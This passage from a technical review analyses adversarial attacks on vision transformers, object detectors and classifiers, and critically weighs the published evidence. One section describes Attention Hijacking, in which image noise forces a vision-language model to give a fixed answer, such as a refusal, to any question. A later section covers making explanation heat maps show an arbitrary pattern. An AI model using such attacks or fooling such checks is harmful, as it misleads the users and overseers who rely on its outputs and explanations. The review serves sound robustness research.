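AFOG comes from Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*. The name stands for Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient, but the attack has no term for the detector's attention. It raises a loss on the predicted boxes and classes. What Yahn and colleagues call attention is a learned map $A$ with one weight per pixel, which multiplies the noise $P$:

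$$x'=\Pi\big(x+A\odot P\big)$$

The map starts at 1 everywhere, and the attacker updates it together with the noise at every step. The map is the attacker's own weighting of the image, so AFOG is not an attention-based attack in the sense used here. AFOG needs nothing from a transformer, so it also works on convolutional detectors. It lowered the mAP of one such detector, Faster R-CNN, from 67.37 to 2.38 on a different set of photos.

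The projection $\Pi$ keeps the image within the ordinary noise budget, so plain PGD could also reach any image produced with the map. The map can only make the search more efficient. Yahn and colleagues report that adding it improved their attack by 15.1% on average and by up to 30.6%, measured as a relative difference in mAP, so ten steps without the map had evidently not found the best noise.

They also tested a variant, AFOG-V, that uses the detection loss to make all objects disappear. The attacker sets the loss function's target to an image with no objects and optimises the noise until the detector finds none. Jayasundara and colleagues leave this variant out of their comparison, but the table includes it, with dispersion as the attention target throughout.

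| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

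On the two DETR models, the attention objective clearly beats both output-loss attacks. On the six DINO models, its lead over AFOG ranges from zero on ConvNeXt to 3.2 points, and AFOG-V is stronger than dispersion on all six.

Dispersion isn't the best target for every detector. On DINO-Swin-L, re-ranking lowers mAP to 1.44 and peak suppression lowers it to 1.59, both below AFOG-V's 2.4. The attention attack is therefore stronger on this model too, if the attacker can try several targets and keep the best. For the other five DINO models, only dispersion results are available.

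The choice among output losses can matter as much as the choice between output and attention. On AlignDETR, another detector that Yahn and colleagues tested, AFOG left 18.1 mAP and AFOG-V only 1.6 within the same budget. An attention objective could therefore look like a large improvement over AFOG but could hardly beat AFOG-V, which leaves little mAP to remove.

The other baselines are even weaker evidence. Jayasundara and colleagues copied their main comparison from Yahn and colleagues, who collected most of it from earlier papers with different budgets and step counts. The comparison includes Attention-Fool's result on DETR, which used a patch rather than faint noise. It omits the DETR-specific version of CW from *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024), which also exploits the losses at intermediate decoder layers.

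### Weights and positions in deformable attention

The DINO detectors use deformable attention. The model predicts both the few positions that a query reads from and their weights from the query alone:

$$o_q=\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_{qk}\,v\big(p_q+\Delta p_{qk}\big)$$

Here $p_q$ is the query's reference position, the $\Delta p_{qk}$ are the predicted offsets, and $v$ is the content at the resulting point. The weights $a_{qk}$ come from a softmax over the $K$ points, but its input scores are not dot products with keys. An attacker can corrupt the weights, the positions or both.

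Jayasundara and colleagues corrupt only the attention weights. Each of their four targets needs only a row of scores, so the attack also works when a query reads from $K$ sampled points instead of all $S$ tokens. If those points are few and close together, evening out or shuffling their weights may not change the mixture much, which may explain why dispersion and permutation do worse on DINO-Swin-L than the other two targets.

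In 2023, Alam and colleagues attacked the predicted positions, which they call pointers, but they used patches with no limit on the change per pixel. Their inward attack minimises the squared distance between the pointers and a location the attacker chooses, so queries from all over the image read from the same place. An outward attack pushes the pointers away from a location. Neither attack needs labels or the detection loss.

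Two further attacks add the detection loss. In one, a patch pulls the pointers towards itself and carries a pattern that causes errors. In the other, called the collaborative attack, one patch redirects the pointers to a second patch that carries the harmful pattern. Alam and colleagues report that patches covering less than 1% of the image reduced average precision on COCO to 0%.

All four attacks also include a term that raises the scores of the sampled points before the softmax. As written, this term sums the scores of all the points a query reads from, so raising them all equally increases the term without changing any attention weight. Most of the redirection therefore probably comes from moving the pointers. Because the attacks are limited to a patch, the result can't be compared with 8/255 noise, and neither group tested faint noise aimed at the positions.

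### Holding an answer fixed when the question changes

*Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an attention objective to make a vision-language model give one fixed answer, such as a refusal, whatever the user asks about an image. The attack adds noise of up to 16/255 to the image. The baseline uses PGD to maximise the probability of that answer for a single question. The new attack adds a term that makes the answer's tokens attend, on average, at least 1.5 times as much to an image token as to a text token. This term applies to attention weights in the language model, not in the image encoder.

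On InternVL-2.5, an open model, PGD produced the exact answer in 92.8% of cases for the original question, 34.1% for rephrased questions and 3.5% for unrelated ones. Attention Hijacking reached 97.8%, 97.1% and 95.7%.

The full attack also optimises over several wordings and shrinks its steps over time, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attention term. An ablation with one target answer removed only that term. Success stayed at 100% on the original question, but fell from 99.6% to 90.7% on rephrased questions and to 14.0% on unrelated ones. The attention term therefore helped most on questions that the output loss had not covered.

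The form of the attention term also matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced the ratio with a term that encourages attention to spread evenly over the image tokens, the success rate on unrelated questions was only 20.0%, barely more than with no attention term.

The noise works across questions but transfers poorly to other models. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues made adversarial images using InternVL-2.5 and tried them on three other vision-language models. They report weak transfer for both their attack and PGD, but give no figures.

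### Image classifiers and the test still missing

The nearest published test on ordinary vision transformers is by Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*. Foundation models are large pretrained networks that others adapt to many tasks, and the attack is meant to work without knowing the task. It compares the attention weights of the clean image with those of the altered one in the last layer, and minimises the sum of their products:

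$$L_{\mathrm{attn}}=\sum_{h}\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\sum_{i,j\geq 2}a^{h}_{ij}(x)\,a^{h}_{ij}(x+\delta)$$

The sum falls when weight moves away from the tokens that had it before. Both indices start at 2 because the formula leaves out the class token. A second loss drives the model's output vector, or embedding, away from its clean value. As printed, the formulas would instead keep the embedding close to that value, so a minus sign seems to be missing. Neither loss uses labels. The attack runs for 250 steps with a version of Adam.

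Silva and colleagues tested three ViT classifiers with noise of up to 2/255. The table shows the attack's success rate in percent on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers.

| Objective | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output loss, PGD | 99.9 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Embedding | 97.9 | 96.5 | 98.1 |
| Attention weights | 86.4 | 85.5 | 83.5 |
| Attention weights and embedding | 98.4 | 97.4 | 98.3 |

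The attention loss alone trails PGD by 13 to 16 points. It also trails the embedding loss, a kind of control that the detector experiments lack. Adding the attention loss to the embedding loss gains less than one point.

Silva and colleagues suggest that relations between tokens matter less for classification than for tasks that depend on fine spatial detail. The architecture offers a simpler explanation. Since a standard ViT reads the class scores off the class token, only that token's row of attention weights matters in the last layer. The patch tokens' rows only update patch tokens that the classifier then ignores. The attention loss covers exactly those ignored rows. If nothing else changed, an attacker could scramble all of them without affecting the prediction. The attack probably succeeds because the noise also disturbs tokens in earlier layers. (In preliminary experiments, however,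 attacking earlier layers' attention worked slightly less well.)

Segmentation models label every pixel and generally use the patch tokens, and the attention loss is much more competitive against them. Silva and colleagues measured mean IoU, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the smaller of two DINOv2 models, it fell from 0.420 to 0.008 under the attention loss, 0.010 under PGD on the segmentation loss and 0.026 under the embedding loss. Depth estimation also depends on spatial detail, but attacking the depth output did far more damage than the attention loss. It raised the smaller model's error from 0.49 to 2.60, compared with 1.50 under the attention loss.

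The classifier results don't show whether an attention term would strengthen PGD, because PGD already succeeds on almost every image at 2/255, leaving little room for improvement. The combined objective also adds attention to the embedding loss rather than the output loss. It uses attention weights, which weakened the attack on DETR-R50, leaving six to eight times as much mAP.

No published test appears to apply an attention-score objective to a plain image classifier under an ordinary noise budget. The detector attack can't be copied directly, because DETR's decoder depends on final-layer rows that a ViT classifier doesn't use. A tester would need to target the class token's row, or the patch tokens' rows in earlier layers. The budget should also be small enough for PGD to fail on some images. For DeiT-S, the limits of 0.001 and 0.003 that Fu and colleagues used would be suitable. The test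 could then compare the output loss, the attention scores, the sum of those two, and an embedding loss at those budgets, with equal steps and restarts, to show whether targeting attention adds anything.

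## Attacks that must work on an unseen model

Attention-Fool, Patch-Fool and the detector attacks all use the target model's own gradients. An attacker who can't inspect the target has to compute the noise on a surrogate and hope that it transfers. Two findings about attention in such transfer attacks seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues found in 2020 that noise transfers better when the attacker aims it at a relevance heat map. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that noise transfers better when the attacker ignores every gradient that passes through the attention weights.

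### Why noise made on one model fails on another

Suppose an attacker runs FGSM on the surrogate. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every entry of the target's gradient have the same size $g$. If the two models' gradients have the same sign for a fraction $q$ of the $N$ pixel values, the target's loss rises by about

$$\varepsilon g N(2q-1)$$

With $q=1$ the noise works as well as a white-box attack, and with $q=0.5$ it has no effect. With $q=0.51$ it has 2% of the full effect. For a 224×224 image, the full effect is about 388 times the typical effect of random noise, so 2% of it is still nearly eight times that of random noise. Slight agreement between two models is therefore enough for some transfer, but the attack can still lose much of its effect.

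Extra steps can make an attack less likely to work on an unseen model, because the attacker starts to exploit features that only the surrogate uses. Wei and colleagues compared FGSM with BIM, which is PGD without the random start, using four transformers as surrogates. Going from FGSM's one step to BIM's ten raised the success rate on DeiT-B from 22.1% to 33.5%, but lowered it on Inception-v3, a convolutional network, from 20.8% to 17.9%. Adding momentum raised the rates to 56.0% on DeiT-B and 39.7% on Inception-v3.

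*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) measures transfer between pairs of ImageNet models with noise of up to 0.062, or about 16/255. For each pair, it uses 1,000 images that both models classified correctly and reports the best result from FGSM, PGD and a momentum attack. BiT is a family of convolutional networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The table gives success rates in percent.

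| Noise made on | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | BiT-50 | A larger model of the same family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 44.0 | 40.8 | 89.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | – | 55.3 | 86.7 |
| BiT-50 | 9.8 | 24.7 | – | 24.9 |

Noise transfers well between the two ViTs and between the two ResNets, but much less well between a ViT and a ResNet. It also transfers better from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 than in the other direction. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports the same asymmetry between ViT-B/16 and Inception-v3.

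Architecture isn't the whole explanation, since BiT-50 and ResNet-50 are both convolutional, yet noise made on BiT-50 fools ResNet-50 only a quarter of the time. Pretraining can matter a great deal too. Mahmood and colleagues attacked a ViT-L/16 trained on CIFAR-10, using a smaller ViT as the surrogate and 10% of the training data. The target kept 92.4% accuracy when they trained the surrogate from scratch and 53.0% when they started from a pretrained one. (A transformer trained from scratch on so few images is probably a poor classifier, which would make it a poor surrogate as well.)

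### Attack on Attention

Chen and colleagues started from the similarity between different networks' heat maps. They show three photos for which the convolutional networks VGG19, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 rely on similar regions, despite their different architectures. If networks generally share these regions, noise that disturbs one network's heat map might also disturb the others'.

They tried four losses. Let $h(x,c)$ be the heat map for class $c$, $y$ the true class, $r$ the class with the second-highest probability and $x_0$ the clean image. The attacker minimises one of these:

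$$L_{\text{supp}}=\|h(x,y)\|_1$$

$$L_{\text{dstc}}=-\left\|\frac{h(x,y)}{\max h(x,y)}-\frac{h(x_0,y)}{\max h(x_0,y)}\right\|_1$$

$$L_{\text{bdry}}=\|h(x,y)\|_1-\|h(x,r)\|_1$$

$$L_{\log}=\log\|h(x,y)\|_1-\log\|h(x,r)\|_1$$

The double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values over the map. The suppress loss shrinks the true class's map. The distract loss moves the map away from its original shape and ignores its overall strength. The boundary loss compares the true class with the runner-up by subtraction, and the logarithmic loss compares them by ratio.

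A three-pixel heat map can illustrate the four losses. The true class has relevance 8, 4 and 0 on the clean image, and 3, 3 and 2 on the altered one. The suppress loss is the sum of these values, so it falls from 12 to 8. Dividing each of the two maps by its maximum gives (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0.67). These differ by a total of 1.17, so the distract loss is −1.17. The runner-up class's map on the altered image adds up to 4, so the boundary loss is 8 − 4 = 4 and the logarithmic loss is log(8/4), or 0.69.

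The full attack adds the ordinary cross-entropy loss to the logarithmic one:

$$L_{\text{AoA}}=L_{\log}-\lambda L_{\text{CE}}$$

Chen and colleagues tested all of these on 1,000 ImageNet photos with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. No pixel value could change by more than 25.5 grey levels, and each attack stopped once the root mean square change exceeded 7 grey levels. PGD and CW had the same limits, so only the objective differed. The table gives success rates in percent on two networks the attacker didn't use.

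| Objective | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (cross-entropy) | 67.8 | 38.7 |
| CW (hinge loss) | 66.6 | 39.6 |
| Suppress | 66.8 | 43.9 |
| Distract | 67.1 | 45.4 |
| Boundary | 50.2 | 34.1 |
| Logarithmic | 74.9 | 50.1 |
| Logarithmic and cross-entropy | 78.7 | 53.3 |

The combined loss beats PGD by 10.9 points on DenseNet-121, 14.6 on Inception-v3, and between 10.7 and 17.1 on the other five networks tested. All the attacks fooled ResNet-50 itself nearly every time, so a white-box test would have shown no difference between them.

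Aiming at a heat map doesn't guarantee better transfer. The boundary loss does 17.6 points worse than PGD on DenseNet-121, and the suppress and distract losses only match PGD there. Chen and colleagues introduced the logarithm because the size of heat maps varies a lot between models, but it probably also changes the balance between the two classes. Each update divides the gradient by its average size, so only the gradient's direction matters, not the overall scale of the loss. The gradient of the logarithmic loss divides each map's contribution by that map's total. While the runner-up's map is the smaller one, this gives the runner-up more weight than it has in the boundary loss.

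The scale of the cross-entropy term is worth checking when reimplementing the attack. Chen and colleagues suggest λ = 1,000 to give both terms a similar variance. But cross-entropy and the attention term, which is the logarithm of a ratio, are usually both single-digit numbers. Multiplying cross-entropy by 1,000 should therefore make it far outweigh the attention term and give roughly the same result as PGD, yet the attack's results clearly differed from PGD's. The code may average cross-entropy over the 1,000 classes, which would cancel the factor.

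### The surrogate, the scaled copies and DAmageNet

Changing the surrogate can matter more than changing the objective. Plain PGD on VGG19 fools Inception-v3 71.8% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the combined attention loss on ResNet-50. Using the attention loss on VGG19 adds only eight points, for a rate of 79.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise crafted on VGG19 transfers so well because the network's heat maps are much clearer than those of other networks.

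A better gradient can also raise the success rate as much as the attention loss does. The scale-invariant method computes the gradient from several copies of the image, each with its pixel values divided by a different power of two. The success rates below again use ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Target | PGD | PGD with scaled copies | Attention loss | Attention loss with scaled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
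| DenseNet-121 | 67.8 | 81.2 | 78.7 | 90.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 38.7 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 66.1 |

On Inception-v3, the attention loss and the scaled copies each add about 14 points alone and 27 points together. The attention loss therefore provides a benefit that the scaled copies don't, but a tester who compares it only with plain PGD will overrate it. The scaled copies also need several gradients per step.

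Chen and colleagues used the strongest combination to make DAmageNet, a fixed set of adversarial images that anyone can run through a classifier:

1. They took all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set.
2. They attacked VGG19 on each image with the combined attention loss and scaled copies.
3. They stopped when the root mean square change passed 7 grey levels. The average in the finished set is 7.23.
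4. They kept the original file names, so the ImageNet labels still apply.

All 13 undefended networks tested misclassify more than 85% of these images, and most of the adversarially trained models tested misclassify more than half. The 13 undefended networks are all convolutional and include VGG19, for which this is a white-box test.

These error rates also count images that a network got wrong before the attack. ResNet-50 has an error rate of 36.65% on the clean images and 93.94% on DAmageNet. If the images it got wrong stayed wrong, the attack fooled it on about 90% of the rest. For NASNet-Large, the most accurate network in the test, the same calculation gives 83% instead of the published 86.32%.

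DAmageNet can't show how much of its effect comes from attention, because there is no comparison set made with the same surrogate and scaled copies but only the output loss. It's still an easy first check. A model that fails on it has a problem, but passing only shows that the model withstood one attack made on one network from 2014.

### Pay No Attention

Wei and colleagues' attack also aims to fool unseen models, but it leaves the objective alone. The attack, called Pay No Attention, ignores the gradient's path through the attention weights and keeps only the one through the values:

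$$\delta o_i\approx\sum_j a_{ij}\,\delta v_j$$

The model still computes its attention weights at every step, but the attacker's gradient treats them as constants. If raising one pixel value would increase the loss by 3 through the weights and reduce it by 1 through the value vectors, BIM raises the pixel value and Pay No Attention lowers it.

Pay No Attention is a pixel-noise attack that deliberately uses an incomplete gradient. Its loss is plain cross-entropy, so it is not an attention-based attack in the sense used here.

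Wei and colleagues first tried the idea on ViT-B/16 with 2,000 images, ten steps and a limit of 16/255. They split the 12 attention layers into three groups of four and tested all eight ways of keeping or skipping the attention gradients in each group. The average success rate on other models rose as they skipped more of the gradients, from 29.92% when they kept them all to 42.47% when they skipped them all.

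Leaving out attention gradients may help an attack transfer to an unseen model for two reasons. One possible reason is that attention is highly specific to one model. The other is that without these gradients, the attacker treats each patch more independently. Earlier work on convolutional networks found that noise transfers worse when its effect depends on interactions between different parts of the image.

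The full method also adds PatchOut, which changes a random 130 of the 196 patches at each step, and a loss term that rewards noise with a larger ℓ2 norm. The table shows average success rates in percent with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Other transformers | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 26.97 | 10.63 |
| BIM + Pay No Attention | 42.47 | 18.75 |
| BIM + PatchOut and length term | 48.82 | 24.55 |
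| BIM + all three | 59.15 | 36.23 |
| BIM + momentum only | 49.10 | 35.63 |

Skipping attention gradients (Pay No Attention) adds between 12.6 and 15.5 points. The gain is a range because BIM scores 26.97% here but 29.92% in the first experiment, although the setup seems to be the same. Skipping the gradients still adds about ten points when the other two parts are already in use. But momentum alone helps more than Pay No Attention alone, and against convolutional networks it does almost as well as the full method. As with Attention-Fool, a weak optimiser in the baseline makes the attention part look more important than it is.

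The effect is large even though the path through the weights carries little gradient in most layers, because BIM uses only the sign of each gradient entry. A small contribution can flip that sign wherever the gradients from the two paths nearly cancel out.

Ignoring part of the gradient barely reduces the attack's success on the surrogate. In a later comparison with momentum added, Pay No Attention fooled its surrogate on at least 99.7% of images. The perturbation limit of 16/255 is large enough that the attack succeeds even with a worse gradient. Under a limit small enough to make the surrogate hard to fool, skipping the attention gradients could well reduce transfer.

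### Token gradient regularisation

That comparison is by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*. They argue that a few tokens with extreme gradients pull the noise towards features that only the surrogate uses. Their method weakens the attention gradients instead of removing them, and treats the rest of the block in a similar way:

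1. Work backwards through the surrogate, one block at a time.
2. Multiply the gradients at the attention map and the small per-token network (the MLP) by 0.25, and those at the layer that produces the queries, keys and values by 0.75.
3. In each channel, set the gradients of the tokens with the highest and lowest values to zero. In an attention map, clear the whole row and column of each extreme entry.
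4. Pass the result on to the previous block, and use the gradient that reaches the pixels for a step with momentum.

The table gives the success rate in percent, averaged over the seven transformers other than the surrogate. Every attack uses momentum, ten steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Variance tuning corrects the gradient using its variation near the image and does not treat attention specially.

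| Surrogate | Momentum only | Variance tuning | Pay No Attention | Token gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.9 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 69.8 |
| PiT-B | 36.7 | 51.1 | 63.9 | 78.7 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 70.1 | 76.2 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
| Visformer-S | 42.5 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 62.7 |

Pay No Attention still improves on a baseline with momentum by 9 to 27 points, but variance tuning, which doesn't modify attention, does equally well on two of the four surrogates. Token gradient regularisation beats both on all four, and in most cases it also does best against ordinary convolutional networks. For example, when attacks built on PiT-B are transferred to Inception-v3, it succeeds on 72.1% of images, compared with 59.3% for Pay No Attention and 36.3% for momentum alone.

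Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to one component of ViT-B/16 at a time. The averages from these tests include the surrogate, so they are a few points higher than those above.

| Gradients regularised | Transformers | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 29.0 |
| Attention map | 67.4 | 38.1 |
| Queries, keys and values | 64.1 | 33.7 |
| MLP | 57.3 | 30.0 |
| All three | 73.6 | 42.7 |

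Of the newer method's three components, the attention map contributes most. Pay No Attention, which removes the attention gradients, also reaches 67.4% on transformers when averaged in the same way, so weakening these gradients works no better than removing them. The newer method's lead must come from the other two components, and extreme gradients outside the attention map evidently harm transfer too.

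Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower variance in the gradients inside the network. In the first four blocks of ViT-B/16, this variance falls from 70.9 with momentum alone to 6.6 with their method. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because multiplying a gradient by 0.25 is enough to cut its variance to a sixteenth.

### Attention gradients in newer attacks

Later attacks mostly still give the surrogate's attention special treatment, but they disagree about where to intervene. *TESSER* (2025) sets attention gradients to zero only in the deeper blocks, on the grounds that deep attention maps are the most specific to one model. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the path through the attention weights is relatively strong in those same blocks.

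Other methods change the forward pass to alter how the attacker's copy of the surrogate attends. The attack in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) drops attention weights at random. Dropping a moderate share improves transfer, which the paper attributes to features that survive when the model uses fewer attention links. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) starts from the similar observation that randomly dropping a few blocks helps. It then diversifies the surrogate's attention maps and stabilises the tokens with values from earlier steps.

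A 2026 review, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, describes two further attacks that treat attention in contrasting ways. Adaptive Token Tuning truncates token gradients to weaken the effect of attention, while Virtual Dense Connection adds extra paths for gradients from deeper attention maps to flow back. If the second attack improves transfer as intended, attention gradients have some use against unseen models, and the best way to treat them may depend on which layers they come from and how the attacker combines them.

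### Are heat maps shared and attention gradients private?

One possible explanation for both findings is that different networks rely on similar regions of an image, but each transformer moves information between tokens in its own way. Attack on Attention would then exploit the shared regions, while Pay No Attention would avoid relying on how a particular model moves information. The two approaches are logically compatible because the first changes the attack's objective and the second changes the route by which the gradient reaches the pixels.

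The evidence that models share heat maps comes from convolutional networks. Chen and colleagues illustrate the similarity with pictures but don't measure it. Their transfer results are stronger evidence. The attention loss beat PGD for every pair of networks they tested, with five different surrogates. CW, which also compares the true class with a rival, did no better than PGD, so comparing two classes can't explain the gain. But an objective on ordinary intermediate features might have transferred just as well, and the comparison didn't include one.

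For transformers, Wei and colleagues claim the opposite, that the regions a model relies on vary significantly from one transformer to another. They base this on the Attention-Guided Transfer Attack, a 2020 method for convolutional networks that maximises the change in a Grad-CAM heat map. With transformers as surrogates, it fooled the target models on only 1% to 4% of images, whereas BIM, the attack they built it on, succeeded on 20% to 35%. Differences between models can't easily explain this gap, because even single-step FGSM did far better and the attack failed just as badly on convolutional targets. The attack may never have fooled the surrogates, since Grad-CAM needs adapting before it works on a transformer. Wei and colleagues give no success rate on the surrogates, so their result is weak evidence about whether transformers share heat maps.

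Pay No Attention and the component tests of Zhang and colleagues give more support to the other half of the explanation, but those tests also show its limits. Regularising the gradients of the queries, keys and values gives about 70% of the benefit of regularising the attention map. The same method also helps when the surrogate is a convolutional network. With a 152-layer ResNet as the surrogate, it raised the success rate on Inception-ResNet-v2 from 50.8% to 67.6%, although neither network has self-attention. Attention gradients seem to be the largest of several sources of overfitting to the surrogate.

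This evidence is indirect, because success rates don't show whether two models' gradients agree. Someone could measure that with two public transformers by splitting each gradient into the part that passes through the values and the part that passes through the attention weights, then counting how often the signs of each part match across the models. If the explanation is right, the signs should match more often for the values part. None of the three groups reports such a measurement, or a numerical comparison of heat maps across models.

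A second test would combine the two ideas on one transformer surrogate by running attacks with cross-entropy and with a heat-map loss, each with and without attention gradients, at the same budget. The heat map needs to be chosen carefully because Chefer and colleagues' relevance method multiplies attention weights by their gradients, so an attacker who treats the weights as constants would also cut off part of the objective. A Grad-CAM map built from the tokens' content would partly avoid this problem.

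The explanation also suggests that attacks targeting attention weights or scores should transfer poorly. Wang and colleagues' attack did transfer weakly, but so did plain PGD, so the result doesn't show whether the attention objective was the cause.

### Blending the gradients of two known models

Because attacks transfer poorly between transformers and convolutional networks, a simple defence is to keep one of each and choose between them at random for each image. Mahmood and colleagues calculate how well this would seem to work to a careless tester, who assumes that the attacker looks at only one of the models. Noise made on a ViT-L/16 fools that model every time but fools a large BiT network only 26.3% of the time, so it should succeed against the pair on (100% + 26.3%)/2, or about 63%, of images.

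Their self-attention blended gradient attack uses both. It is a white-box attack, so it doesn't solve the problem of an unseen model, but it does produce a single image that has to fool two very different ones. At each step, the attacker takes the sign of a weighted sum of the two gradients:

$$G=\alpha_{c}\nabla L_{c}+\alpha_{t}\,\phi\odot\nabla L_{t}$$

The subscript $c$ stands for the convolutional network and $t$ for the transformer. The map $\phi$ is the transformer's attention rollout multiplied by the image. Both losses are ordinary output losses, so attention is used only to weight the pixels.

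On a transformer alone, this weighting would do almost nothing. Rollout values and pixel values are never negative, so multiplying by $\phi$ can't reverse the sign of a gradient, and the attack uses only the sign. The map matters only where the two models' gradients have opposite signs. If the convolutional network's weighted gradient at one pixel is −2 and the transformer's gradient is +3, then with $\phi=0.9$ the sum is +0.7, which has the transformer's sign. With $\phi=0.1$ the sum is −1.7, which has the convolutional network's sign. The weighting therefore gives the transformer more influence over pixels where its attention is strong and the convolutional network more influence over the rest.

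The attack succeeded against the random pair on 74.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 84.4% of CIFAR-100 images. The main text reports 91.8% for ImageNet, but the robust accuracies in the supplement (13.3% and 12.0%) imply a success rate of about 87%.

Most of the gain may come from the weights $\alpha$. With equal weights on CIFAR-10, the transformer kept 94.9% accuracy while the BiT network kept 0.1%, because one gradient dominated the other. With weights of 0.9998 for the transformer and 0.0002 for BiT, they kept 27.3% and 24.7%. The simpler attack that Mahmood and colleagues use for comparison has neither tuned weights nor an attention map, so the comparison doesn't isolate the map's effect. Running the full attack without the map, and with the weights retuned, would measure that effect.

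The pair is harder to attack when the attacker can't see the models. Mahmood and colleagues trained a surrogate on the pair's outputs for the whole CIFAR-10 training set, then used the surrogate's gradients to attack the pair. The pair kept 57% accuracy, 26.2 percentage points more than a single model. However, they used only one surrogate, and training one from each model family and blending their gradients might lower the pair's accuracy considerably.

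## Checking whether changed attention caused the error

Papers on attention attacks often show a model's attention map before and after the attack. These maps can show that attention moved from the object to the patch, but not that the move caused the wrong prediction. The attacker changed the pixels, which determine both the attention weights and the content that those weights mix. The error may come from the content, with the shift in attention as a side effect.

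*Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) makes a similar inference. It attributes vision transformers' tolerance of naturally corrupted patches to attention, which lets the models ignore them, and illustrates this with attention maps. The maps are consistent with that explanation, but a naturally corrupted patch may contain little misleading content, in which case the model could answer correctly however much attention the patch received.

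### Errors with little change in attention

In the plots by Fu and colleagues, DeiT-S's attention hardly moves under PGD noise but shifts clearly under Patch-Fool. Each plot averages the weights over all the heads in a layer and shows only where the centre patch attends. Averaging can hide a change. If one head moves 0.3 of its weight from the dog to the grass and another moves 0.3 the other way, the average stays the same, but the layer's output still changes because the two heads mix different values. The model also computes the class scores from a different token than the centre patch. Under noise of this strength, DeiT-S still correctly classifies about 14% of the photos it classifies correctly without noise, so a reader needs to know whether the plotted photo was one of them.

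Patch-Fool differs from PGD in its perturbation budget as well as its attention term, so the attention term may not cause the whole shift in attention. Gu and colleagues found that a patch optimised only on the output loss also draws some of DeiT's attention.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, measured the change in attention over many images. Two of their attacks use the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. One changes the waves' magnitudes (their strength) and the other changes their phases (their position). A third attack changes the pixels directly. All three raise the output loss while keeping the image close to the original. They calculated the correlation between DeiT-S's rollout maps for the clean and attacked images, where 1 means the two maps have the same pattern.

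| Attack | Average correlation of rollout maps |
|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.873 |
| Phase | 0.886 |
| Pixel | 0.918 |

The changes were faint. Kim and colleagues report their strength as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of about 50 decibels, where

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

and MSE is the mean squared change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. At 50 decibels the MSE is 0.00001, so the root mean square change is 0.0032, or 0.8 of a grey level.

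Kim and colleagues write that the phase attack disturbs attention more than the other two, and suggest that this explains why transformers are especially vulnerable to it. Their averages don't support this, since the magnitude attack gives the lowest correlation. DeiT-S is also a poor choice of model for this argument. They describe it as an exception among the transformers because it is vulnerable to the pixel attack, probably because it learned from a convolutional network during training. The attack that disturbs attention least therefore seems to be among the most effective on DeiT-S.

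The correlations still don't prove that predictions change while attention stays the same. Kim and colleagues note that attack success rates are low above 45 to 50 decibels, so the averages probably include many images that DeiT-S still classified correctly. A tester should calculate the correlation only for images that fooled the model, and compare it with the correlation under random noise of the same strength.

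In *Discerning the Chaos* (2024), the last-layer attention weights of a transformer that predicts attributes such as gender changed slightly even under unintentional noise. In one example, Gaussian noise left the predicted label unchanged but lowered the model's confidence by 25%.

### Changing the map without the prediction, and the reverse

A relevance heat map can't cause an error, because the model never uses it. It can still be a useful sign of what the model relies on, but only if the map and the prediction change together. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can change an image almost imperceptibly so that the heat map takes on an arbitrary pattern while the network's output stays roughly constant. In the paper's illustration, the altered heat map displays a sentence saying that the explanation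 was manipulated. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) had already argued that such explanations are easy to disturb.

An attacker can pursue this goal by minimising an objective such as

$$\|h(x+\delta)-h^{\star}\|^2+\gamma\,\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the heat map, $h^{\star}$ is the pattern the attacker wants and $z$ is the list of class scores. The first term pulls the map towards the pattern, and the second keeps the scores where they were.

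Dombrowski and colleagues relate the weakness to the geometry of the network. A function of one variable gives the basic idea:

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$$

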